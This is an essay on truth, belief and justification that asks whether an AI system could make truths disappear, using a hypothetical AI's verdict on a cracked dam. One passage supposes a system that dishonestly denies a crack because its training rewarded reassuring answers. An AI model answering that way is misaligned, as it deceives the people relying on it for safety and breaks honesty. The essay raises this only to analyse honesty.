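# Objective truth and advanced AI: whether machines could make truths disappear, and how to know and justify what they take to be true

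## What it could mean for AI to make a truth disappear

Objective truth is what is true regardless of what any person or machine believes. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, authors, technologists and some academics have warned that artificial intelligence may end it. Others in the same fields have replied that AI will help people see the world more clearly. People in this debate use "truth" to mean several different things, which are easier to tell apart when applied to a single concrete claim.

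Suppose a concrete dam stands above a town. After months of work with acoustic sensors, its engineers report that the dam has a hidden crack, meaning a fracture more than a metre long and wholly inside the concrete. The company that runs the dam gives the same data to an AI system that has outdone these engineers on every structural problem anyone has given it. The system's answer is that the dam has no such crack. Draining the reservoir and drilling to find out would take a year.

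### Truth, belief, justification and knowledge

The engineers and the system disagree about a proposition, which is what a sentence claims about the world, as opposed to the words it uses. "The dam has a hidden crack" and "La presa tiene una grieta oculta" express the same proposition. The figure of one metre fixes the meaning of "crack", so the engineers and the system cannot both be right. Large concrete structures commonly have hairline cracks, and if the engineers counted those while the system did not, the two would be talking about different propositions and both could be right.

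The proposition is true if the dam has such a crack and false if it does not, regardless of what sensors, engineers or software detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads even if nobody has any way to tell. On this view, which is the ordinary one, truth concerns how things are, and how anyone could show it is a separate question. Some philosophers instead hold an epistemic theory of truth, which defines truth by what people could know, verify or justifiably believe. The unchecked coin is a harder case for them.

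To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Outright belief is something close to a commitment, whereas credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer with a credence of 0.6 that the crack exists thinks it more likely than not but does not outright believe it. "Machine belief" will mean whatever the AI system takes to be true, according to the test of belief under discussion. Using the term does not imply that the system is conscious.

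*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on training AI systems to give honest answers, distinguishes truthfulness, which depends only on the state of the world, from honesty, which also depends on what the speaker believes. If the concrete is cracked but the system believes it is sound, its denial that there is a crack is honest but untruthful. If the concrete is sound but the system believes it is cracked, and denies this because its training rewarded reassuring answers, the denial is truthful but dishonest.

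Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, which is different from what makes it true. Suppose a dam's sensors pick up an echo that nearly always comes from a fracture, but in this dam comes from an old seam between two pours of concrete. The engineers have excellent reason to believe in a crack that does not exist. If a dam does have a crack, and a night watchman believes in it only because he dreamt of it, his belief is true but unjustified. A person can also have justification for something she does not believe. A manager who has the echo readings but refuses to believe that anything is wrong with her dam has what epistemologists call propositional justification for believing in the crack. If a horoscope later persuaded her that the crack was there, she would still lack doxastic justification, because her belief would rest on the horoscope and not on the readings.

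Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman say justification depends entirely on the believer's evidence, while process reliabilists say it depends on whether the belief came from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. The dispute may matter more for the system than for the engineers. If the system's verdicts on dams were right 99 times in 100 and nobody could say why, a reliabilist would have grounds to call the latest verdict justified, but an evidentialist would ask what evidence it fits.

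The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. If the concrete has no crack, the engineers do not know that it has one, however sure they are and however good their sensors are. Most epistemologists accept all three conditions as necessary, though a few have questioned whether knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing may still know the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, because he once learned it and never forgot.

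However, the three conditions do not seem to be enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770 CE, described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, happen to find water under a rock. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. In the dam example, suppose the engineers take the echo from the old seam as proof of a crack at the north end, and infer that the dam has a hidden crack. Unknown to them, it does have one, but at the south end. Their belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

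Requiring that the belief not rest on any falsehood does not solve the problem either. Suppose a manufacturer shipped a thousand sensors, of which 999 report a crack in whatever they touch, and the engineers happen to own the one that works. It reports a crack, and there is one. The engineers' belief rests on no falsehood, but it is still hard to call it knowledge. (In Alvin Goldman's 1976 version, a driver looks at the only real barn in a county full of painted fronts.) A company that had picked the one sound AI system out of a thousand equally confident bad ones would be in much the same position. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, but the dam example does not depend on one. It depends only on knowledge requiring truth and ruling out this kind of luck, whereas truth, belief and justification can each occur without the other two.

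### Five readings of the fear

With these terms in hand, "AI will make truth disappear" can mean at least five things.

1. A truth stops holding though nothing in the world has changed. The fracture sits in the concrete on Monday and again on Tuesday, the same to the last grain. Yet once the system has come into use, it is no longer true that the dam has a hidden crack.

2. Truth comes to be whatever the machine believes. There is still a truth about the dam, but it consists in the system's verdict. The engineers could not be right against the system, and the system could not be wrong. If it revised its verdict overnight, the truth would change overnight as well.

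3. The machine changes the fact. The system controls the pumps that inject grout, and it fills the crack. Or it controls the gates, and holds the reservoir so high that sound concrete fractures.

4. The fact stands but people lose the evidence for it. The fracture is still there, while the sensor logs are gone, or sit among so many fabricated logs that nobody can pick out the real ones.

5. People or machines drop the concept of truth, or stop caring whether claims are true. The company asks only whether a report will satisfy its insurer, and buys a system that writes satisfying reports. Whether the dam has a crack is a question that nobody in the building raises any more.

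Only the first two are about truth itself. Filling or causing a crack changes the dam, and the proposition becomes false or true as a result, just as it would if people had repaired the concrete. Losing the evidence affects knowledge, because people lose their justification while the fracture remains. Dropping the concept concerns social practice or, if a machine drops it, what its makers built it to aim at.

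Each reading therefore needs a different kind of support. Showing that truth consists in a machine's verdict would take an argument about what truth is, which a survey of chatbot users could not provide. Estimating how many sensor logs will survive the next ten years requires empirical evidence rather than a theory of truth.

The sorting depends on the ordinary view of truth, and much of the philosophical disagreement is about that view. If truth were what someone could verify, then destroying all the evidence anyone could use to verify the crack might also destroy the truth about it. Similarly, if truth were a social agreement, a society that stopped agreeing on facts would have less truth in it, not just more trouble finding it.

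### The fear in public, and the case against it

People who voice the fear seldom say which of these they mean, and their wording often suggests one meaning while their argument supports another. On 15 May 2025 The Free Press, an American media company, held a debate in San Francisco before an audience of 900 on the motion that the truth will survive artificial intelligence. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke for it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Nicholas Carr, who writes on the human costs of technology, spoke against it. According to The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, 68 percent of the audience backed the motion at the start, and Carr and Lanier won by persuading 23 percent to switch to their side.

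In the debate, Carr treated truth as a social ideal, according to *Will AI save or destroy us* (The Oak Leaf, 2025), which covered a Californian college's screening that October. *Truth and technology*, Cheaney's radio commentary of July 2025, quotes his complaint that a student who hands an essay to a chatbot gets the illusion of knowing something without the work of learning it. Lanier argued that people are easy to fool, that computer science has set itself the goal of building machines that pass for human, and that Silicon Valley earns its money from third parties who pay for users' attention. He blamed the concentration of wealth and power around the owners of AI, not the language models behind chatbots. The Free Press' programme notes, *Will the Truth Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, make a stronger claim, without offering any measurement, that people's ability to tell the real from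 the fabricated "is approaching zero".

Li replied that every technology that changes lives has also done harm. Fires burn, cars crash and printed books can spread lies, but she held that such risks are manageable. She argued that machines have no values of their own, so what AI does to the truth depends on people. She had used AI to help with a question from her toddler about Pokémon that she could not answer, and with her worry that her immigrant parents might fall while she was away. In her view, people seek the truth and use AI as a tool for doing so. Srinivas likewise traced technology to human curiosity. He told the audience that this was his first proper debate and that he had asked Perplexity for the other side's arguments and for replies to them. People laughed, and Cheaney suspects that he had just proved his opponents' point. The episode can also count in his favour, since it meant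 that a novice had seen the strongest objections to his view before the debate.

In these accounts, the two sides agree on more than the motion suggests. Both hold that the outcome is up to people, but they disagree about whether people will use AI to learn or to avoid the effort of learning. Their dispute is about knowledge and social practice, and a physical fact, such as a crack in a dam, could remain the same whichever side is right.

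Mikhailov (2025), the director of the organisation DataDotOrg, predicts more plainly that people will give up on truth altogether. Writing in January 2025 about life in 2035, he expects that once AI has written or altered most of what people read, they will assume that everything could be fake and stop believing that objective truth is possible or even desirable. He expects them to judge information only by whether it helps them reach a goal. He also foresees a return to "correlative, rather than causal, thinking". The dam's operators would act on a pattern in the sensor data that tends to precede leaks, without asking what causes it. Some academic work makes a related claim about science, that truth in data science is "post-truth" and different in kind from the truth that traditional science pursues. The term is harsher in politics, where a philosopher writing in Scientific American uses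 it for a society in which blatant lies are routine and politicians can tell them without condemnation.

Bolder wording is also common. The publisher's description of Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* (2026) says that "facts were facts", that even this is now changing, and that AI may rewrite reality without us. Taken literally, this means that the facts, or truth itself, would change. The book's own errors were a more ordinary problem with evidence, which someone could still correct. Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* recounts that within weeks of publication The New York Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the book. Rosenbaum, who had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude, took responsibility for them. The journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words the book attributed to her, but readers believed she had, and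 had some reason to, until a reporter asked her. Rosenbaum said that the errors do not diminish the book's larger questions about truth and trust.

*Cómo distinguir lo real en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish-language opinion piece in Infobae, asserts that the veracity of information no longer depends on whether it corresponds to reality. This sounds like a claim about truth itself, but a few lines later the piece grants that a lie repeated a thousand times may become only a "psychological" truth and not a real one, which limits the claim to what people believe. It also credits the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo with a version of the worry in 1989, that the mass media carried so many reconstructions of events through so many channels that the idea of a single reality began to dissolve.

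Both pessimists and optimists about AI and truth invoke George Orwell's Ministry of Truth, the office in *1984* that rewrites old records. *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)* (2025), a paper that proposes an AI designed to unsettle its users, warns that present systems risk becoming a new one. The danger it describes is smooth, authoritative answers that hide how complicated a subject is, rather than a machine that decides what is true. An article in Ripon Forum, an American political magazine, uses a similar label to argue the opposite. It holds that nobody can program truth into a machine, that people have to discover it through open debate, and that with enough freedom AI could deepen their grasp of reality.

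Cheaney also expects truth to survive, because she believes it exists outside the human realm, a reason she does not attribute to either team in San Francisco. Her grounds are religious, and someone who does not share them will want a different argument. But her answer is about truth itself, so it bears directly on whether a machine could make it untrue that the dam has a crack by denying it.

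## Why a machine's belief does not make a claim true or false

If the dam has a hidden crack and the AI system believes that it has none, the ordinary view is that the system has made a mistake. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. The sentence "The dam has a hidden crack" is true if and only if the dam has a hidden crack.

2. Whether the dam has a hidden crack depends on the state of its concrete, and not on what any person or machine believes about it.

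3. Therefore no change in belief alone, however intelligent the believer, changes whether the sentence is true.

The word "alone" matters because a system that acts on its belief can change the concrete, for example by pumping in grout. The second step is a claim only about concrete. If the system changed its belief about the dam, that would change the truth of "The system believes that the dam is sound." The argument also assumes that the words keep their meaning throughout.

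### What the T-schema proves

The first step is an instance of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's T-schema. His standard example was that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The two halves look alike, but *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) explains that the left half names a sentence by putting it in quotation marks, while the right half uses that sentence to talk about snow. Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply every equivalence of this form. No single equivalence defines truth, because each covers only one sentence.

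Few people reject these equivalences when they are stated in plain words. Tarski mentions a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90 percent agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. One well-known kind of exception is the sentence "This sentence is not true". The schema implies that this sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. Tarski avoided this by keeping the word "true" out of the language whose sentences it describes and putting it in a second language, used for talking about the first. The sentence about the dam does not mention truth, so this paradox does not affect it.

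The schema rules out one version of the fear about AI, in which the truth about the crack disappears while the crack itself remains unchanged. If the hidden crack is still in the concrete on Tuesday, then the sentence "the dam has a hidden crack" is true on Tuesday. Anyone who denies this must reject the equivalence, and Tarski pointed out that a person who rejects it for snow ends up claiming that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is not white.

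However, the schema is consistent with the strange version in which truth is whatever the machine believes. Suppose someone holds that the dam has a hidden crack if and only if the system believes that it does. Combined with the first step, this implies that the sentence is true if and only if the system believes it. Anti-realists, who think that the facts depend in some way on minds or on what minds can find out, can also accept the schema. An idealist who thinks that dams consist of ideas can agree that the sentence is true if and only if the dam has a crack, and disagree only about what a dam is. When a critic complained that the schema committed logic to an uncritical realism, Tarski replied that it was "completely neutral" between realists and idealists.

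So the schema cannot establish the second step. But anyone who accepts the schema and holds that the machine decides the truth must also say that the machine's verdict settles whether there is a break in the concrete.

### Why the crack does not depend on the verdict

*The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay by the AI writer Yudkowsky, explains the difference between belief and reality. It starts with a psychological test for young children. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. Children under about four point to the box, where the marble is, while older children point to the basket because they keep track of Sally's belief separately from the marble's location.

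Yudkowsky says he needs separate words for belief and reality because his beliefs determine what he predicts, but only reality determines what happens. A man who is sure he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall. The same applies to the dam system, which predicts that a drill will bring up an unbroken core. If the core comes up in two pieces, something other than the system's belief must have produced that result.

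If the system's verdict determined whether a dam was cracked, the system could never be wrong about any dam. That is hard to accept once there is more than one system. Suppose the company runs two copies, gives one an extra week of data, and gets opposite verdicts. The same concrete would then be both cracked and uncracked. The obvious way to avoid this contradiction is to admit that one copy is mistaken, but then great intelligence does not guarantee being right. Someone could reply that only one copy has the power to settle facts, but they would have to explain why that copy can determine the state of the concrete when a nearly identical one cannot.

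How a machine investigates also supports the second step. Yudkowsky imagines an AI, designed by hand rather than trained like a language model, that is 98 percent confident that it is daytime and the sky is clear. It expects its camera to register blue if the day really is clear, not whenever it believes the day is clear. It can write "night" into its own memory, but it does not expect this to darken the sky. If someone ships its computer to another continent and the camera registers black, it concludes that its earlier belief was wrong and replaces it.

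The dam system likewise takes in sensor readings and revises its estimate. If its belief determined whether there was a crack, the readings would be irrelevant, and editing the system's memory could repair the dam. It would also be unclear what the system's uncertainty was about. A system with a credence of 0.9 that the dam is sound has a credence of 0.1 that it is not, which is hard to make sense of if its opinion fixes the state of the concrete.

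None of this changes as the system gets more intelligent. Better reasoning makes its beliefs more likely to match the actual condition of the concrete. But even if the system never made a mistake, the crack would explain the verdict, not the reverse. The crack sends back an echo, the sensors pick it up, and the system draws its conclusion. The crack may even have formed before the system was built. Similarly, a perfect thermometer always agrees with the temperature, but changing the number on its display doesn't warm the room.

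Beliefs and the world are different things, but they interact, so people can discover from the world that a belief is false. Yudkowsky gives the example of an untied shoelace. Light bounces off the lace into the eye, nerve signals travel to the brain, and a person who was sure that the lace was tied finds out that it is not. He uses this example to answer a sceptical objection he takes seriously, that no one can step outside their own mind to compare a belief with reality. On this view, when I call your belief true, I am only comparing it with my own, so "truth" may be just a way of claiming authority. In any case, the objection is about how people find out whether a belief is true, and it gives no reason to think that the concrete depends on what they find.

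These considerations are not a proof. Investigators treat the answer as independent of them, but this shows only how investigation works, and an idealist can say that it would work the same way in a world made of ideas. She also has to allow that individual minds make mistakes, though, so her view gives little support to anyone who thinks that one machine's opinion is final. The view that truth is what an ideal inquirer would believe, versions of which Charles Peirce, Hilary Putnam and Michael Dummett explored, is a harder case because such an inquirer might be unable to go wrong by definition. But any actual machine has limited data and can disagree with its own copy, so for actual machines the case for the second step is very strong.

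### Correspondence and deflation

The argument uses the word "true" without explaining what truth is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the correspondence theory, truth is a relation between what someone believes or says and some part of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that it is true to say of what is that it is. Philoponus, an early commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which belongs to neither the shoe nor the foot alone. In a modern version from 1912, Bertrand Russell held that a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does.

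A person can improve a shoe's fit by changing the shoe, but the system does not make it true that the dam has a crack by coming to believe it. "Belief" can mean either the state of believing or the thing one believes. If the system gives up its denial, its state changes, and it goes from having a false belief to having a true one because it now accepts a different proposition. That proposition, that the dam has a crack, fitted the broken concrete before the change as well as after it.

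Correspondence theorists have trouble explaining truths about what does not exist. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example "there are no hobbits", which is true although it is unclear what in reality it could correspond to. "The dam has no hidden crack" raises the same puzzle if the dam is sound. Some philosophers accept negative facts to which such claims correspond. Another option would be to say that the claim about the dam corresponds to the whole mass of unbroken concrete. Under either answer, the system's opinion plays no part in making the claim true.

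The argument therefore works on the correspondence theory, but that theory, like the schema, does not establish the second step. Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, notes that a person can hold both that truth is correspondence to facts and that the facts depend on minds. The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart held both views.

Deflationists think it is a mistake to look for the nature of truth. In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later wrote that when we call the sentence "snow is white" true, we call snow white. Tarski inspired many deflationists but was not one. He treated the schema as a test that any theory of truth must pass, and left open whether there was more to say about truth.

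According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), most deflationists say that even if "true" adds so little, languages have the word because it lets people generalise. A manager who trusts the system completely might want to say that if it reports that the north dam is sound, then the north dam is sound, that if it reports a leak in the spillway, then the spillway has a leak, and so on for every report it could make. The manager can say all of this at once with "Everything the system reports is true".

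The three-step argument is even simpler on this view. Asking whether a machine's belief could change the truth that the dam has a crack is the same as asking whether it could change the crack, and the second step already answers that. Such a thin kind of truth is no easier to lose, because there is nothing the machine could take away while leaving the crack in place.

Critics object that deflationists cannot explain why truth depends on the world. It seems right that the proposition that the dam has a crack is true *because* the dam has a crack. But if the two halves of that sentence are necessarily equivalent, it seems one can replace the first with the second and get "The dam has a crack because the dam has a crack", which explains nothing. Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, argues that his view is compatible with saying that propositions are true because of how the world is. Others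 reply that "because" does not allow such replacements, even between necessarily equivalent claims. The dispute continues, but the first step of the argument uses only "if and only if", so it does not depend on the outcome.

Crispin Wright argues that even this thin notion of truth differs from justified assertion. Before anyone drills, the engineers may lack sufficient grounds to assert that the dam has a crack, but it does not follow that they have grounds to assert that it has none. Yet if it is not true that the dam has a crack, it follows that it is true that it has none. Wright thinks this difference makes deflationism unstable. Horwich and Hartry Field reply that deflationists can accept the difference, whereas Ian Rumfitt argues that they can account for the behaviour of "not true" with a notion of justified denial and need no standard beyond justification. If Wright, Horwich and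 Field are right about the difference, "what the system has good grounds to assert" cannot simply replace "what is true", even for someone who thinks that truth has no deep nature.

### Relativism

Relativists reject a more basic assumption, that a claim can be true without being true *for* someone. Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, wrote that man is the measure of all things, which makes him the father of relativism according to Kahn (1998), in *Protagoras (c.490–c.420 BC)*. In the modern version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, "is true" is short for "is true for X", where X is a person, a culture or a framework of beliefs. The crack could then be real for the engineers and unreal for the system, with no neutral position from which to decide between them.

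In the *Theaetetus*, Plato attacked Protagoras's relativism, the doctrine that whatever a person believes is true. One of his objections, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism* describes, is that the doctrine would make everyone infallible. This is especially implausible when two people make incompatible predictions, since events will show that at least one of them was wrong. His more famous objection is that the doctrine refutes itself. Most people believe it is false, so Protagoras must accept that their belief is true and his doctrine is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Protagoras notes that Democritus also accused the doctrine of refuting itself, and Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, describes the charge as still the primary criticism of relativism about truth.

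Relativists reply that the charge assumes the absolute truth that they reject. If Protagoras is consistent, he should admit only that his doctrine is false *for his opponents*, and it can still be true for him without contradiction. This reply has some force, so it would be too quick to dismiss relativism as a simple contradiction. Steven Hales concedes that "everything is relative" is inconsistent, but argues that "everything that is true is relatively true" is not. *Paradox and Relativism* likewise defends the logical coherence of a radical relativism, without claiming that it is plausible.

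Still, the reply has problems. If relativism is only true for relativists, it is unclear why anyone else should be moved by their arguments for it. Harvey Siegel adds that it is hard to say what "true for me" means. It has to mean more than "I believe it" and less than "it is true", and he doubts that relativists can find anything in between. If it only means "I believe it", then saying "the dam is sound" is true for the system just means that the system believes the dam is sound, which the engineers already knew.

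Even if all truth were relative, a machine would not decide what is true for everyone. The system's verdict would be true for the system and the engineers' verdict would be true for the engineers, so the system could not make the crack disappear for them by denying it, however intelligent it was. Some relativists hold a more moderate view, that a claim is true for someone if they would believe it after reasoning well by their own standards with all the relevant information. On that view, the system could be wrong by its own standards. If the system and the engineers both accept what a drilled core shows, they may also share enough standards for the claim to have the same truth value for both.

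The American philosopher Richard Rorty comes closer to supporting the fear that machines could make truths disappear. He wrote that there is nothing to say about truth or rationality beyond describing the procedures our society uses to justify beliefs. On his account, "true" is a compliment for beliefs that "we" think are so well justified that they need no more justification for the moment. Suppose our society came to settle every engineering question by asking the AI system. Rorty's account then seems to imply that people would call its answers true, and that there would be nothing further to say about whether they were.

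Rorty's claim concerns what people can usefully say about truth, so it does not show that agreement can change the concrete in a dam. His phrase "for the moment" also allows that a community may later discover it was wrong. If everyone accepted the system's verdict on the dam and it then leaked through a fracture, it would be useful for people to say that the verdict had been well justified but false. Rorty rejected the label "relativist" because he did not think that all beliefs are equally good, and he called his position ethnocentrism. Putnam and Paul Boghossian were not persuaded that it differed much from relativism.

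Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) argues against the idea that there are many incompatible but equally valid ways of knowing the world. He discusses the dispute between Galileo, who defended the Copernican theory, and Cardinal Bellarmine. A relativist about justification says that the evidence supported Copernicus only relative to one system of standards. Boghossian takes this to mean that "this evidence justifies that belief" is always short for "according to the standards I accept, this evidence justifies that belief". He argues that nobody can state this view coherently, because the relativist has to rely on some standards, such as deduction and induction, as if they held for everyone. Wright objects that Boghossian's reading misdescribes the relativist, who thinks the original claim can be true as it stands, though only relatively true. He also says that judging by a standard is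 different from judging what the standard requires.

The same dispute could arise in practice at the dam. The system may rely on patterns in the sensor data that no engineer would count as evidence, and there may be no neutral way to show whose standards are better. Even if Boghossian is wrong and justification is relative, it would not follow that the existence of the crack is relative too, because two investigators with incompatible standards of evidence can still be investigating the same piece of concrete.

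### When the words change

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote in 1962 that we may want to say astronomers after Copernicus "lived in a different world". Many readers took him to mean that facts depend on the prevailing theory, though he later backed away from such a radical view. An advanced AI system might drop or redefine many human terms, which could also make it seem that the facts had changed.

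When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, the sentence "Pluto is a planet" became false because the word's meaning had changed, although Pluto itself stayed the same. A schoolteacher who said it in 1990 meant that Pluto was a planet in the older, looser sense, and that proposition is still true. Tarski tied the truth of sentences to particular languages because the same words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another.

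The same could happen with "crack" if the system reserved the word for fractures more than two metres long. A fracture of a metre and a half would then be a crack in the engineers' sense but not in the system's, even though the two agreed about the concrete. Or the system might drop the word and describe the dam only as a map of stiffness at ten million points. Perhaps nobody would then express the old proposition, but a proposition can be true without anyone asserting or believing it.

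A machine, or the people who build it, could redefine "true" to mean "affirmed by the system". Tarski, considering a similar possibility, said he would not feel hurt if a world congress of truth theorists voted to give the word "true" to a rival concept and call his own "frue". By the same reasoning, if the dam were cracked and the system denied it, "The dam has a crack" would be frue, and the people living below the dam would still have good reason to care whether it was frue.

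Discovering that a term never referred to anything is different from redefining it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston. Later chemists discovered that there was no such substance, so "Burning wood releases phlogiston" had never been true. Some philosophers would call that sentence false. Others would treat it like "The present King of France is bald", which on one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* expresses no proposition, because there is no such king. In either case, chemists did not turn a truth into a falsehood when they stopped believing in phlogiston.

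Some terms may be empty in a worse way, because they have no meaning. In Yudkowsky's invented example, a professor teaches that certain novelists are "post-utopians" and that "colonial alienation" is the sign of a post-utopian. The students learn to answer one phrase with the other, though possibly neither phrase is about anything. They could still write out an instance of the T-schema for "Elaine is a post-utopian", so they can't use the schema to tell whether the term means anything.

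A system that understood medicine or physics much better than people do might show that many terms in those fields refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. This is perhaps the most reasonable form of the idea that AI will make truths disappear. People who had built careers on these terms might feel that truths were vanishing, but they would be learning that they had been wrong all along. The system would need evidence that the terms refer to nothing, and ceasing to use them would not be enough. "Crack" is unlikely to be such a term, because it means a break of a certain length, and a drill can bring one up.

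### Disagreement as evidence

Suppose, finally, that the system uses "crack" exactly as the engineers do and still denies that there is one. Its denial may be very good evidence. If it has been right about 99 dams out of 100, the engineers should take seriously that they may be mistaken and check whether their echo comes from an old seam in the concrete. How far they should defer to a better-informed machine is a question about justification. But if the claim that the dam has a crack is false, it is false because the concrete is unbroken, not because the system denies it.

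Suppose the company discovers that it sent the system data from a different dam. The denial is then no longer a reason to doubt the crack, though neither the concrete nor the verdict has changed. If the denial made the claim false, the mix-up would not matter, since the system did deny it. Treating the denial as evidence also leaves the company with a reason to drain the reservoir and drill. A company that thought the denial made the claim false would have nothing left to check, and if the dam later gave way along a fracture the system had ruled out, the company could not say what the system had got wrong.

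## If truth is what an ideal inquirer would believe

The earlier argument that belief alone cannot make a claim true assumed that the state of a dam's concrete does not depend on minds. Epistemic theories of truth challenge that assumption by tying truth to what inquiry could establish if it went well enough. On these theories, if a machine became the best inquirer there will ever be, it might seem to decide what is true. This is the strongest philosophical case for fearing that AI could make a truth disappear.

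### Truth as the outcome of inquiry

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that a true opinion is one on which all investigators are "fated" to agree in the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later spoke less of fate and more of where scientific inquiry would lead if it continued indefinitely. Peirce wanted to know what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. He accepted that a true belief corresponds to reality, but thought this was correct only in name until someone explained what the correspondence consists of. His answer was that a true belief would hold up however far people inquired. *Truth and Reality* explains that he also defined reality in terms of truth, as whatever a true opinion is about.

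In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam held a related view called internal realism, on which a claim is true if people would be justified in asserting it under ideal conditions. On this view, the engineers' present evidence could mislead them about the crack, but evidence gathered under ideal conditions could not. In Michael Dummett's anti-realism, a claim can be true only if someone could verify it. His model was mathematical intuitionism, which ties a formula's truth to the proofs mathematicians can construct.

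Crispin Wright's version uses superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if someone has or could have grounds for it that would survive any amount of scrutiny and new information. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, considers this the most promising theory of its type but goes on to reject it. The engineers' claim about the crack would be superassertible only if their echo readings, or some other evidence of the crack, would stand up to every test of the sensors and every core that anyone could drill. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, replies to Timothy Williamson's objection that superassertibility could take the place of truth only in very limited areas of discourse.

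The main attraction of these theories is their answer to scepticism. A sceptic suggests that people could investigate for ever and still miss the truth, because they might be brains in vats or victims of a demon. If truth just is what long and careful investigation would lead to, that suggestion makes no sense.

### The best inquirer there will ever be

Wilson (2017), in *The Transhumanist Philosophy of Charles Sanders Peirce*, argues that Peirce's theory gives people who want the truth a reason to build a superhuman intelligence. Wilson reasons that everything real would appear in Peirce's final opinion, but reality probably exceeds what human brains can grasp, so only a greater intelligence could keep approaching that opinion. Peirce tied the progress of inquiry to an "indefinite community" of inquirers, and Wilson points out that its members need not be human. In 1887 Peirce asked how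 much of the business of thinking a machine could do.

Someone who fears the machine could go further and argue that if truth is what the best inquiry would conclude, and the AI system at the dam conducts the best inquiry there will ever be, then the truth about the dam seems to be whatever the system concludes.

The argument mistakenly treats the best inquiry there *will* be as the best there *could* be. The system based its verdict that there is no crack on a particular set of acoustic readings. Even if no one ever drills, a drill might have brought up a broken core. If it would have, further inquiry would have overturned the verdict, so the verdict is false on Peirce's theory. Putnam and Wright would have to agree, since the system's grounds would not survive better information. On this point, epistemic theories give the same result as the ordinary view of truth.

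Peirce said explicitly that actual agreement is not enough to make a belief true. In 1908 he wrote that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it cannot be "any actual satisfaction", only the kind that would remain if inquiry were carried as far as it could go. If the system became so respected that nobody checked its work, its verdict might stand for a thousand years without passing another test, but Peirce would not have called it true on those grounds.

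A theory that made an actual machine the standard of truth would be much cruder. Hoffmann discusses what the philosopher James Van Cleve calls the "oracular theory of truth", on which a statement is true if and only if one's favourite oracle pronounces it. Van Cleve uses it as an extreme case, and nobody in this debate defends it. Replacing the ideal inquirer in Peirce's theory with the company's AI system would produce a version of the oracular theory.

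The machine might one day meet the ideal conditions, but somebody would have to establish that it had, and Putnam came to see this as a serious problem for his own theory. Checking from inside one's current theory would be circular, and internal realism rejects the God's-eye view needed to check from outside every theory. Partly for this reason, he moved in the 1990s to the view that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that actually obtain. Even a machine that met the conditions could not choose its conclusions. Peirce held that real things affect our senses according to regular laws, so what ideal inquiry would conclude about the dam depends on the dam. A machine that changed its mind for no reason would no longer be an ideal inquirer.

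The vagueness of the ideal gives the fear more support. In *Truth as an Epistemic Ideal*, Nolt (2008) uses a formal model of inquiry to argue that truth defined in this way is "distressingly dependent" on how one conceives of idealised inquiry. For example, whether it is true that the dam has a crack may depend on whether ideal inquiry can include drilling or only listening from the surface. A company that defined ideal inquiry would then have some influence over what counted as true. But this seems to be a reason to doubt the definition of truth, because redefining "ideal inquiry" does not change the dam's concrete.

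### Facts that nobody can recover

The harder cases for epistemic theories of truth are those in which even ideal inquiry seems to start after the evidence is gone. Suppose a dam's owners demolished it in 1950, ground it into gravel, and kept no records. On the ordinary view, the dam either had a hidden crack or did not, though nobody will ever find out which. But if truth is what further inquiry would establish, and no further inquiry would establish that the dam was cracked, then it is not true that it was cracked, even if the crack had been there for decades.

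Peirce raised this problem, citing forgotten historical details and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation would fail to answer any meaningful question if carried far enough. In 1902 he suggested that after another hundred centuries of accelerating science, people might find that the sound waves of Aristotle's voice had somehow recorded themselves. A superhuman machine makes this optimism a little less strange, since it might reconstruct a good deal from traces that people cannot read.

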